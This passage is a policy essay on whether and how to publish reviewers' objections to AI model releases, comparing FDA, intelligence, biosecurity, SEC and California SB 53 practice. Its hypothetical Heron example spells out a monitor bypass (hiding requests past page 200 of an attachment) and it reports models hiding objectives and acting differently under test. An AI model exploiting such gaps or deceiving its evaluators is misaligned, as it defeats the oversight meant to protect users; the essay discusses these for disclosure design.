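The FDA removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details from the letters, but leaves in the company's name. Dickos, Butler and Wicks (2025), in *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow*, identify the federal rule that generally governs what counts as confidential. Trade secrets are typically formulas or manufacturing processes, while the reviewers' main objection is usually about something else, such as whether a trial showed any benefit. Lurie and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the letters cited a problem with safety, effectiveness or both, so most should still make sense without the manufacturing details.

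Reviewers of Heron, Northlake's imaginary AI model, could publish a disagreement in the same way:

> Two of the five reviewers thought Northlake had not shown that the filters work, because its testers tried only simple requests. One reviewer got past the filters by [removed]. The other three reviewers thought the remaining risk was acceptable for a limited release.

The missing words would help an attacker, but a customer can follow the dispute without them. Leaving out secret information works less well when that information is the evidence, as it often was in METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

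It also matters who makes the redactions. The FDA redacts its own letters, and the unnamed manufacturer wanted the agency to notify companies first so they could contest what it left in. That seems fair if there is a short deadline, because a company may recognise a secret that the agency's staff would miss. An AI developer usually has much more power because it can make the redactions itself.

The approval packages and rejection letters show the advantage of a legally required, fixed format over voluntary publication. The FDA has to publish a package for every new drug it approves, so publishing a disagreement does not suggest that something unusual has gone wrong. Nobody has to take the risk of proposing it, and a new commissioner cannot drop the requirement. Because every summary has to cover disagreements, a summary without any is at least weak evidence that the reviewers agreed, and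 researchers can count disagreements across hundreds of drugs. The FDA published the rejection letters voluntarily, and a petition was enough to interrupt their publication.

AI developers could adopt a similar format by including a standard entry for unresolved objections in every release's system card, even if only to state that there were none. A company could still comply by writing that reviewers had minor differences and resolved them through discussion. This would be harder if the dissenters wrote the entry themselves, as they do in Europe, and if nobody could alter it once it was final.

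## Dissent about secret or dangerous information: the 2002 Iraq estimate and the bird flu papers

The FDA can usually remove a trade secret from a letter and leave the reviewers' objection readable. This is harder when reviewers disagree about secret intelligence or a dangerous experiment, because their reasons may also reveal sensitive information. US officials faced this problem with an assessment of Iraq's weapons in 2002 and with two papers on bird flu in 2011 and 2012.

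### What readers of the Iraq white paper did not learn

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. In September 2002, during a debate about going to war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Such estimates normally take months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks. The estimate was secret, but three days after it was finished, on 4 October, the director of central intelligence published an unclassified version, the white paper.

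Agencies that disagreed with the majority could record their dissent in the secret text. Two of the dissents concerned nuclear weapons, including a dispute about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

| Subject | Dissent in the secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq had a full programme to get nuclear weapons | "Most analysts" thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme |
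| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons |
| Drones | The Air Force's intelligence director did not think Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents | "Most analysts" thought one drone was probably for delivering biological agents |

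The white paper therefore hinted at the dispute about the tubes, but readers could not tell who disagreed. This mattered because the Energy Department had the government's nuclear experts, and the Air Force led the technical analysis of drones. "Most" was also a generous description of the majority on the tubes, which included two agencies that mainly collect intelligence. The four agencies that weigh evidence from every kind of source were split two to two. A vote count from reviewers of an AI release could mislead in the same way if the only two objectors out of seven were also the only biologists.

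The drafters also removed signs of doubt. The official overseeing the white paper told them to avoid the word "we", because he did not know whether the paper would have a named author. He considered this a matter of style, but it turned several sentences that began "we judge" or "we assess" into statements of fact. The drafters also dropped an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile.

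The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public, and that leaving out the dissenters' names had given readers an incomplete picture of the debate. The National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents, also called the white paper misleading.

At least one objection was missing even from the secret text. A State Department analyst disagreed with the majority about the drones but did not join the Air Force's dissent. The analyst told the committee that this was probably because of "the speed of the process". An AI evaluator with four working days could easily leave out an objection for the same reason.

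### Did secrecy justify the omissions?

The officials had a security reason for not naming the agencies. They avoided mentioning disagreements between agencies in public documents because the country concerned might learn which cover stories were believable. If Iraq read that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it could publicly claim that they were, even if it was using them to build centrifuges.

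That worry is reasonable, but the drafters did not act on it consistently. Anyone in Baghdad who read the white paper could learn that some American specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, which was the cover story. The drafters withheld only the name of the specialists' employer. Naming the Energy Department would have made the cover story somewhat more convincing, but it would also have told Americans that their government's nuclear experts believed it.

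The White House released much of the missing text in July 2003 to answer criticism that it had used flawed intelligence to justify the war, according to CBS News' *WMD War Heats Up* (2003). The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the passages that the public had not seen in October 2002. They include the State Department bureau's explanation of its dissent, most of which is ordinary reasoning. The bureau thought the evidence of a nuclear programme was inadequate. It accepted the Energy Department's view that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. In another passage, it called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

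By July 2003 the war had removed Saddam Hussein's government, so the release does not prove that all of this was safe to publish nine months earlier. The bureau's reasons included how Iraq had tested the tubes and how little it had done to hide its attempts to buy them. In 2002 these remarks might have helped Iraq work out what American intelligence could see. But they fill only part of one sentence, and officials could have cut them and still published the bureau's name, its conclusion and its opinion that the evidence was too weak.

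The CIA continued to withhold most of the estimate. The version it released in June 2004 had text on only 14 of its 93 pages, and nearly all of that text had been public for a year, as the National Security Archive pointed out.

Nobody found the weapons, and the Senate committee judged the estimate's conclusions overstated or unsupported, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). Publishing the dissents would have corrected only some of those conclusions. None of the three agencies disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the Energy Department agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Readers would have had good reason to doubt the claims about tubes and drones, but no new reason to doubt the rest.

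### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. But Anthony Fauci of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) testified in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012) that nearly 60 per cent of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections since 2003 had died. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers about altered H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The papers might help health officials recognise a dangerous virus in nature, but might also help someone make one.

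The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the bird flu papers. The board advised them to print the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The advice was not binding. Officials also promised to give people with a legitimate need secure access to the details.

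The plan was sensible in principle, but the board was still calling for such an access system when it met again in March 2012. Without one, redaction would keep the details from health officials in affected countries as well as from attackers. Redacting a reviewer's objection to an AI release has the same weakness if nobody has arranged in advance who outside the company may read the full text.

By March both teams had revised their papers and explained their results further. The board then voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by only 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications.

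NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because his viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the viruses did appear to be both. The majority expected the data to help health officials monitor the virus, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority doubted that existing monitoring systems could use the data soon, and warned that attention to these mutations might distract from more important ones in nature.

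A reader can follow this argument, and see what further evidence would help settle it, without learning how to alter a virus. The board could therefore protect the details without hiding the dispute. Its chair, Paul Keim, told the Senate that the split vote was "highly significant" because it showed that the board still saw great potential for misuse.

### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, who ran an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He then wrote a six-page letter to NIH, whose staff had organised the meeting, and shared it with the rest of the board. The letter leaked on 13 April, two weeks after the vote. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes his complaints in detail. It appeared in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's centre publishes.

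Osterholm thought NIH had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's advice would affect them. Nobody who monitored the virus on the front line spoke about whether the data would be useful there. Osterholm also called the classified security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard.

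Keim partly agreed. He told the Senate that the speakers were biased, but that board members were used to questioning other scientists' work and had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours. The briefing was harder to defend. Many members left it believing that full publication would add little to the risk of misuse and that withholding the papers would do political harm. Keim thought this had greatly influenced the decision. But the supporting evidence was classified at a higher level than the briefing, and most members were academic scientists who had to take the assessment "on faith".

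The board's published findings mention the classified briefing but not that members could not check it. One sentence admitting this would have revealed no secret and would have helped readers decide how much weight to give the majority's view. AI reviewers who rely on a developer's summary of tests they cannot see could add such a sentence to their redaction statement.

NIH rejected Osterholm's charge, replying that he had misunderstood some points and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). By then the government had already accepted the board's advice, announcing on 20 April, a week after the leak, that it supported full publication of both papers, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported.

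MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* reports that Osterholm denied leaking the letter. He had written it for people who had attended the closed meeting, and it mentioned an unpublished finding that Fouchier had disclosed there. The leak made that finding public before anyone could decide whether to remove it. Keeping a dissent private is therefore not always the safe choice, because a private text can leak and may contain more dangerous material than one written for the public.

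Keim also complained that the leak had made constructive discussion harder. The board could have limited the damage by releasing its full findings sooner. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported them on 16 April, after the public had already read one angry member's letter, so the board's careful account of the disagreement came second. Osterholm might have written to NIH anyway, because the official account covered the papers but not the conduct of the meeting.

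### Which part of an objection is dangerous?

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses the bird flu papers as one of its cases. It recommends considering how much a piece of information would help both good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. Reviewers can apply this advice by dividing an objection into four layers.

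| Layer | Iraq's aluminium tubes | Fouchier's bird flu paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of disagreement | Agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for | The board split 12 to 6 |
| Severity | The Energy Department doubted one piece of evidence for a nuclear programme, and the State Department's bureau doubted the whole case | Six members opposed publishing the data, methods and conclusions |
| Reasons | The tubes suited rockets better than centrifuges | The altered viruses appeared to be as dangerous as the natural one |
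| Technical detail | What American intelligence had observed, and how | How to alter the virus |

For each layer, the reviewers should ask what an attacker could do only after reading it, and then ask the same about a customer or a regulator. In the bird flu case, nearly all the danger was in the technical detail. In the case of the tubes, some of the danger was in the reasons, because Iraq could have used the rocket explanation as a cover story.

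The philosopher Bostrom (2011) names these differences in *Information Hazards*. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data, even if they are already known. Technical detail is usually a data hazard, and a reason can be an idea hazard. The fact that reviewers disagreed can be an attention hazard, but an attacker learns much less from it than from technical detail or reasons.

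Reviewers should therefore cut technical detail first. They should remove a reason, or hide how serious the objection is, only if they can explain what an attacker would gain from knowing it. The white paper did nearly the reverse with the tubes. It printed the sensitive idea but removed the names that would have shown readers how seriously to take it.

### A cyber objection at three lengths

Suppose an evaluator finds a flaw in Heron, the model from the imaginary developer Northlake, and writes this for the company:

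> We advised Northlake to delay Heron's release. Northlake uses a monitor to stop Heron from writing code for breaking into computers, but the monitor skips everything after page 200 of an attached document. We put our requests on page 201, and Heron wrote working attack code in 31 of 40 attempts. A criminal with little training could do the same. Northlake had tested the monitor only with typed requests.

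The remark about page 200 is obviously dangerous, because anyone who reads it can use it within minutes. The sentence about typed requests looks like harmless criticism of Northlake's testing, but an attacker could infer from it that attachments are worth trying. The evaluator needs to rewrite that reason as well as remove the method:

> We advised Northlake to delay Heron's release. Northlake uses a monitor to stop Heron from writing code for breaking into computers. We got past the monitor in most of our attempts, using a method Northlake's own tests did not cover. A criminal with little training could do the same. We have left out the method, although our conclusion depends on it. A government institute has read the full version.

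A bank can learn from this that the monitor fails, that Northlake's tests missed the problem, and that an attacker would need little skill. The bank has to trust the evaluator about the method, but the institute can check it.

The shortest version contains only the disagreement and its subject:

> One external evaluator advised Northlake to delay Heron's release because of the risk of cyberattacks.

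The bank now cannot tell what the evaluator found, but it knows enough to ask Northlake for an explanation, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

The evaluator could publish the full version once Northlake has repaired the monitor, since the trick with page 201 would no longer work. But if the evidence was a set of instructions Heron had written for making a pathogen more dangerous, the evaluator might have to withhold them permanently, because they would still work after Northlake fixed its filters.

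### When one line is already too much

One objection is that this test underestimates attackers, who may find a public warning useful even if it contains no recipe. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to a colleague that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy they were to make.

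A short notice about Heron could have a similar effect. Suppose an attacker thinks finding a way past the monitor would be worth 100 hours of work. Searching would take 40 hours and would succeed if a weakness exists. The attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one does, so the search is worth only 20 hours and they don't bother. If the one-line notice raises that chance to 50 per cent, the search is worth 50 hours and they start looking. The redacted version is worse because it confirms that a weakness exists and that a beginner could exploit it, which suggests the search will be short.

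The size of this effect depends on what attackers would have done anyway. An attacker who already saw a 45 per cent chance of a weakness would have searched without the notice. Many people probably try to get past a popular new model's safeguards in its first days, and they would learn little from a one-line objection. Such an objection is more likely to do harm when it concerns a safeguard that few people have thought of attacking.

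A redaction can also reveal what it hides. If the evaluator had blacked out the words about page 200, readers would have seen a gap in a sentence about attached documents and could have guessed the rest. Rewriting the whole passage avoids this. If evaluators leave out their methods for getting past safeguards only when those methods worked, attackers can infer from the omission that a way through exists. Evaluators can prevent this by leaving such methods out of every public report, including reports on tests that the safeguards passed.

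If even one line would help attackers, delaying the notice is better than never publishing it. The evaluator could publish it when Northlake repairs the monitor or after 30 days, whichever comes first, so that Northlake does not control the date.

During the delay, Northlake should not claim more than its reviewers believe. Much of the harm in the Iraq white paper came from the confident sentences left after the drafters removed the doubts. Northlake could write that it does not know whether the monitor would stop a determined attacker, which is true of many safeguards and does not reveal a particular flaw. The institute that holds the full objection could check the wording, much as METR compared Anthropic's public and private statements about how fast its research was going.

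## Market-sensitive objections: regulators' letters to listed companies

Companies that sell shares to the American public must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). SEC staff review many of these filings and write to the company when something looks wrong or unclear. They criticise a document the company wrote about itself, as METR does when it reviews a risk report, and the SEC has had to decide when investors should see that criticism. AI developers will soon face this question too. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI has hired lawyers for its own listing, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

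### Letters that appear after the review

In a comment letter, SEC staff may ask a company to justify a figure, add a missing fact or change its accounting. The company has ten days to respond, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, and the staff can then write again. Deloitte's *1.4 Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* reports that staff settled more than 90 per cent of reviews from 2019 to 2023 after one or two letters. Deloitte thinks this may be partly because staff telephone companies to speed up reviews, so the published file can omit some of the discussion.

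The SEC publishes the letters and the company's replies together. When it began in May 2005, it waited at least 45 days after the end of a review. SEC (2011) announced a shorter minimum of 20 business days, starting in January 2012. The wait begins only when the review ends, so a dispute that lasts six months stays private for about seven months.

The SEC publishes its letters sooner when a filing is so poor that staff put off reviewing it. The SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018) describes a policy of releasing these letters separately, within ten calendar days of sending them. Similarly, AI evaluators could immediately publish a statement that they had too little time to reach a conclusion, like Apollo Research's about Claude Opus 4.6, because it needs no negotiation.

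The delay in publishing the SEC staff's comment letters matters most when a company first sells shares. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its filing in June 2026 so that staff could review it before any sale. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* explains that a company resolves the staff's comments before the SEC clears the offering, and that the SEC releases the letters at least 20 business days later. People who buy shares on the first day therefore can't read the staff's objections.

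Companies can't treat the SEC's clearance as an endorsement. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not approved the shares or judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. Telling investors otherwise is a crime. The British and American AI institutes attached a much milder version of this notice to their 2024 test reports.

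### An entry for unresolved comments

Item 1B of the annual report, "Unresolved Staff Comments", limits a company's ability to keep the letters private indefinitely by never settling with the staff. Larger listed companies must describe any written staff comment on their earlier reports that they believe is material, if they received it at least 180 days before the end of their financial year and it is still unresolved. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may also explain its own position.

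Apple's entry under "Unresolved Staff Comments" in its 2023 annual report reads, in full, "None." Most companies' entries look like this. The rules require a company with an open dispute to describe it.

In the system card for Northlake's imaginary model Heron, an entry of this kind might read:

> One objection remains unresolved. An external evaluator told Northlake on 3 March that its tests of Heron's filters were too easy to support the claims in this document. Northlake disagrees and has not run harder tests.

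However, AI developers should not copy the details of Item 1B. The company itself decides which comments are material and writes the description. The 180-day requirement can also delay disclosure for a long time. If staff write to a company in August 2026 and its financial year ends in December, the comment is too recent for the report published in early 2027 and would first appear in early 2028, about 18 months after the letter.

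### What happens to share prices

The best evidence about the SEC's delay in publishing its letters comes from those that question when a company counts a sale as revenue. Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans (2016), in *SEC Comment Letters and Insider Sales*, found that insiders, such as executives, traded significantly more than usual before these letters became public. At companies that many investors were betting against, insiders traded at three times their normal level. Share prices fell slightly when the letters came out, then fell another 1 to 5 per cent over the next 50 days. The later fall was larger where insiders had sold more.

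An executive who sold $500,000 of shares before a 3 per cent fall would have avoided a $15,000 loss, which the buyers would have borne instead. Dechow and colleagues cannot show that each insider sold because of a letter, since an executive may already know that business is bad, but the executives had read letters that the buyers had not.

The slow fall in prices suggests that few investors read the letters at first. Posner, who writes about securities law for the law firm Cooley, notes that prices responded faster when more people downloaded the letters. Comment letters as a whole have no clear average effect on share prices, probably because many concern small points. Publishing criticism of a company therefore does not always cause a crash in its share price.

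Publication may also make a review more useful to investors. Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019) compared SEC reviews from before and after the SEC decided to publish its letters. Once the letters were public, share prices responded more strongly to the earnings that companies announced after a review. Investors may have trusted the figures more, or learned more from them, because the company knew outsiders would read the staff's questions. But American companies had to meet new rules on financial controls at about the same time, which makes the effect of publication harder to isolate.

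Investors react to disagreement among experts when it is easy to see. Since 2002, the Federal Reserve has named dissenting voters in the statement it issues immediately after each interest-rate meeting. Madeira and Madeira (2019) found that share prices rose after unanimous decisions and fell when someone dissented. Most dissenters wanted higher interest rates, which tend to hurt shares, but the difference remained after they controlled for the direction of policy. The statements include very little of a dissenter's reasoning, so even a bare vote count on an AI release might move a developer's share price.

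### Who gains from a delay?

Companies sometimes defend a delay in publishing an objection as protection for investors, who might otherwise panic and sell over a mistaken one. The delay protects people who already own shares at the expense of those who buy before the objection is published.

Suppose Northlake's shares are worth $100 if Heron's filters work and $90 if they don't. An evaluator says the filters don't work, and informed investors would give the evaluator a 60 per cent chance of being right. The price should fall to $94 if the objection is public, but it stays at $100 if the objection is secret.

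| | Evaluator is right (60%) | Evaluator is wrong (40%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone buys at $94, after publication | Loses $4 | Gains $6 | $0 |
| Someone buys at $100, during the delay | Loses $10 | $0 | Loses $6 |

A mistaken objection hurts people who sell at $94, but on average they get a fair price given what was known that day. During the delay, buyers overpay by an average of $6, which goes to the sellers, who may include Northlake's own executives.

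Real investors are slower and less well informed than this, as the response to the SEC's letters shows. An alarming phrase in an AI evaluation might also push the price far below $94. Both problems are reasons to write the objection clearly and print the developer's reply beside it.

A delay can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping a flaw from attackers until Northlake repairs it, but insiders should not trade in the meantime. Dechow and colleagues suggested that the SEC encourage companies to bar insider sales during a review. Posner points out that this could be painful if the review lasts months. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report took nine weeks, so a similar ban at a listed AI company would be inconvenient but not extreme.

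Market sensitivity is a much weaker reason for secrecy than an information hazard, because publishing market-sensitive information to everyone at once removes the unfair advantage of knowing it early, while publishing instructions for a weapon makes them more dangerous. The SEC's delay in publishing its letters gives companies and staff time to finish an argument, but it disadvantages investors.

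### Twelve months to fix a fault

American law gives audit firms a stronger reason to accept criticism quietly and act on it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies and publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, without naming the clients. But under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it must keep its criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. Otherwise, the board can publish it.

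Firms have a reason to fix problems quickly if doing so keeps the inspection report private and spares them embarrassment. Inspectors may also write more frankly, since a firm has less reason to dispute the wording of a report that may never be published.

Critics object that investors keep relying on the firm's audits without knowing about its problems, and that outsiders cannot check whether the firm has fixed them adequately. The wait for publication can also be much longer than a year. In October 2011 the board published criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a report it had issued more than three years earlier, in May 2008.

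An AI version would need a deadline of weeks, and the evaluator would have to confirm the repair. Anthropic's changes to Claude Opus 4 would not have been enough to keep Apollo's advice private, because Apollo never tested the repaired model.

The rule also suits objections about repairable faults better than objections to the release itself. Northlake can fix a filter, but if an evaluator thinks it should not have released Heron in March, it can't undo the release. Even when a fault has been repaired, it would be better to publish a short account afterwards than to keep it secret permanently, as the audit rule does. Otherwise nobody could learn that Northlake regularly releases models with faults and repairs them a month later.

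### What Anthropic told investors

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes warnings that models could act harmfully without human intervention and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result."

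In a way, Anthropic acknowledged disagreement among its own staff. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes in full a sentence from the company that begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concern is that advanced AI without proper safeguards could threaten humanity. An investor learns that some people at Anthropic worry about this, but not how many, about which models, or whether they objected to a release.

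Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The risk section is enormous, but a company can write a great deal about what might go wrong without giving readers anything to check. Long lists of risks also help protect companies from lawsuits, because investors who lose money will find it harder to argue that they weren't warned.

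Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will go ahead with embedding evaluators in the company, but that its other proposals for slowing AI development depend on the whole industry. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, thinks monitoring is the weakest part of Anthropic's governance. He notes Anthropic's disclosures that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test and that its monitoring does not cover every deployment. The company also says it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. An outside evaluator could help with each of these problems.

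The law does not require companies to tell "the whole truth" in such filings, although Lansing says it does. In a 2024 case about Macquarie Infrastructure, the Supreme Court ruled that a company's silence violates the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Prospectus rules are stricter, but they too require particular facts rather than everything an investor might want to know.

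An unresolved objection could still make a routine warning misleading. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for presenting the misuse of users' data as something that could happen when it already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. If Northlake wrote that its safeguards "could fail" after an evaluator had got past them in 31 of 40 attempts, its investors might make the same argument. A published objection would help them show what Northlake knew and when.

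### What evaluators know before investors do

An evaluator with inside access probably holds market-sensitive information. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if this failed. From August to October 2026, METR measured how far this had gone. Anthropic filed for its listing three days before METR finished that work and ten days before METR published its estimate. During that time, METR's staff knew things about Anthropic's progress that any buyer of its shares would have wanted to know.

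People can profit from such knowledge even before a company is listed. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate of Anthropic's value on prediction markets, where people bet on events, fell by about 4 per cent after news of its third-quarter revenue. An evaluator's employee could also trade shares in a listed company that depends on the developer, such as a chip supplier.

METR has rules to prevent leaks (METR, 2026). Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. It also tells them not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies, although METR can do so in official communications. These rules are sensible, but they make the official report the only place where an evaluator's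 staff can disagree with a company based on what they saw.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A fuller rule would also cover bets, and shares in the company's suppliers and rivals.

Evaluators who warn the public are in a different position from people who trade. In 1973 a former employee of the insurer Equity Funding told the financial analyst Raymond Dirks that the company was committing a massive fraud. Dirks investigated and tried to interest *The Wall Street Journal*, but he also told clients, who sold more than $16 million of shares before the public found out. The SEC censured him, but the Supreme Court cleared him in 1983 because the former employee had wanted to expose the fraud and had gained nothing from the tip.

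An evaluator should not rely on receiving the leniency shown to Dirks, whose clients avoided losses at other people's expense. Publishing an objection to everyone at once avoids that unfairness. The developer and evaluator could agree on a date and release the objection outside trading hours, with the developer's reply.

The reason Anthropic gave for removing evidence from METR's November assessment concerned rival developers, not investors. This is partly reassuring, because a developer allowed to redact anything likely to move its share price could remove almost any serious objection.

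### Would developers choose milder reviewers?

A listed developer has more to lose from inviting a critic. Anthropic told investors that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage its business. It also wrote that regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinize it more closely than they do less transparent competitors. If publishing objections costs a developer money, the developer might choose an evaluator that rarely objects, give a strict one less access, or stop using outside evaluators.

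Rules borrowed from the SEC would work less well for AI developers, because they can choose their evaluators, while a company that dislikes an SEC comment letter can't ask for a different regulator.

The best evidence on choosing reviewers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay the private auditors who measured their emissions. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, whose measurements other people sometimes checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the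 improvement came from taking away the factories' choice of auditor. Measuring pollution is also easier than judging whether an AI model might deceive people.

No comparable experiment exists for AI evaluators, but METR acknowledged in its report on four developers in spring 2026 that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the design of the exercise and some of its judgements. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which would be especially useful to an investor or customer choosing between them.

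Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the independence test that accountants must pass. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it gives METR. The comparison with accountants is fair within limits, but their independence rules have not solved the whole problem, because companies still choose their auditors.

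Developers' behaviour so far does not show that they avoid strict evaluators. Anthropic gave METR more access a few months after the critical review of May 2026, and OpenAI has also invited METR in. Anthropic may even benefit from a demanding evaluator, which would reassure its customers more than a weak one would. Gadinis notes that the company's biggest customers are businesses, such as banks and insurers, that pay for trust and predictability.

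But Anthropic made those choices before it had public shareholders. One of its other new evaluators is Accenture, a consultancy that has been Anthropic's commercial partner since 2025. Accenture may do the work well, but it has more to lose than a donor-funded evaluator if it upsets Anthropic.

Outsiders could more easily spot a drift towards milder reviewers if every system card listed the evaluators the developer invited, the access each received, and any that had worked on the previous model but not this one. The developer and the evaluator could each explain the change, since a developer may have good reasons for replacing an evaluator, such as the evaluator's lack of expertise.

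## What AI laws and company policies require to be published

None of the main AI rules published by December 2026 expressly requires a developer to tell the public that a reviewer disagreed with a release. California requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The EU's code of practice comes closest to a rule on dissent, because companies that follow it must explain to a regulator how evaluators' input affected the decision to release a model.

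### California's transparency reports

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and the report can be part of the system card. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

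Suppose Northlake releases its imaginary model Heron although an external evaluator got past the cyber monitor and advised a delay. Northlake writes:

> One external organisation tested Heron for cyber risks over four working days.

That probably satisfies the clause about evaluators. Northlake must also summarise the finding that the monitor failed in its report if its safety framework treats the outside test as one of the company's own risk assessments. But SB 53 does not require Northlake to mention the advice to wait, because that advice is not a test result.

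SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Northlake could not claim that its evaluator had found Heron safe. Saying nothing about the evaluator's advice may not break this rule. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an executive who honestly thought the evaluator was wrong might rely on that exemption. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

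SB 53 lets the developer redact its report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. This rule does little for dissenters, because the developer writes the summary and can leave out an objection without redacting anything. SB 53 also doesn't give anyone outside the company a right to the evaluator's full report.

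The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to a California State Assembly analysis that called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments.

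### Which employees can speak, and to whom

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and killing someone. These employees should include many internal reviewers. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

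The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. A reviewer who got past Heron's filters and received instructions for a weapon could probably meet this standard. A reviewer who only thinks that Northlake's tests were too easy to show that the filters work would have more difficulty meeting it.

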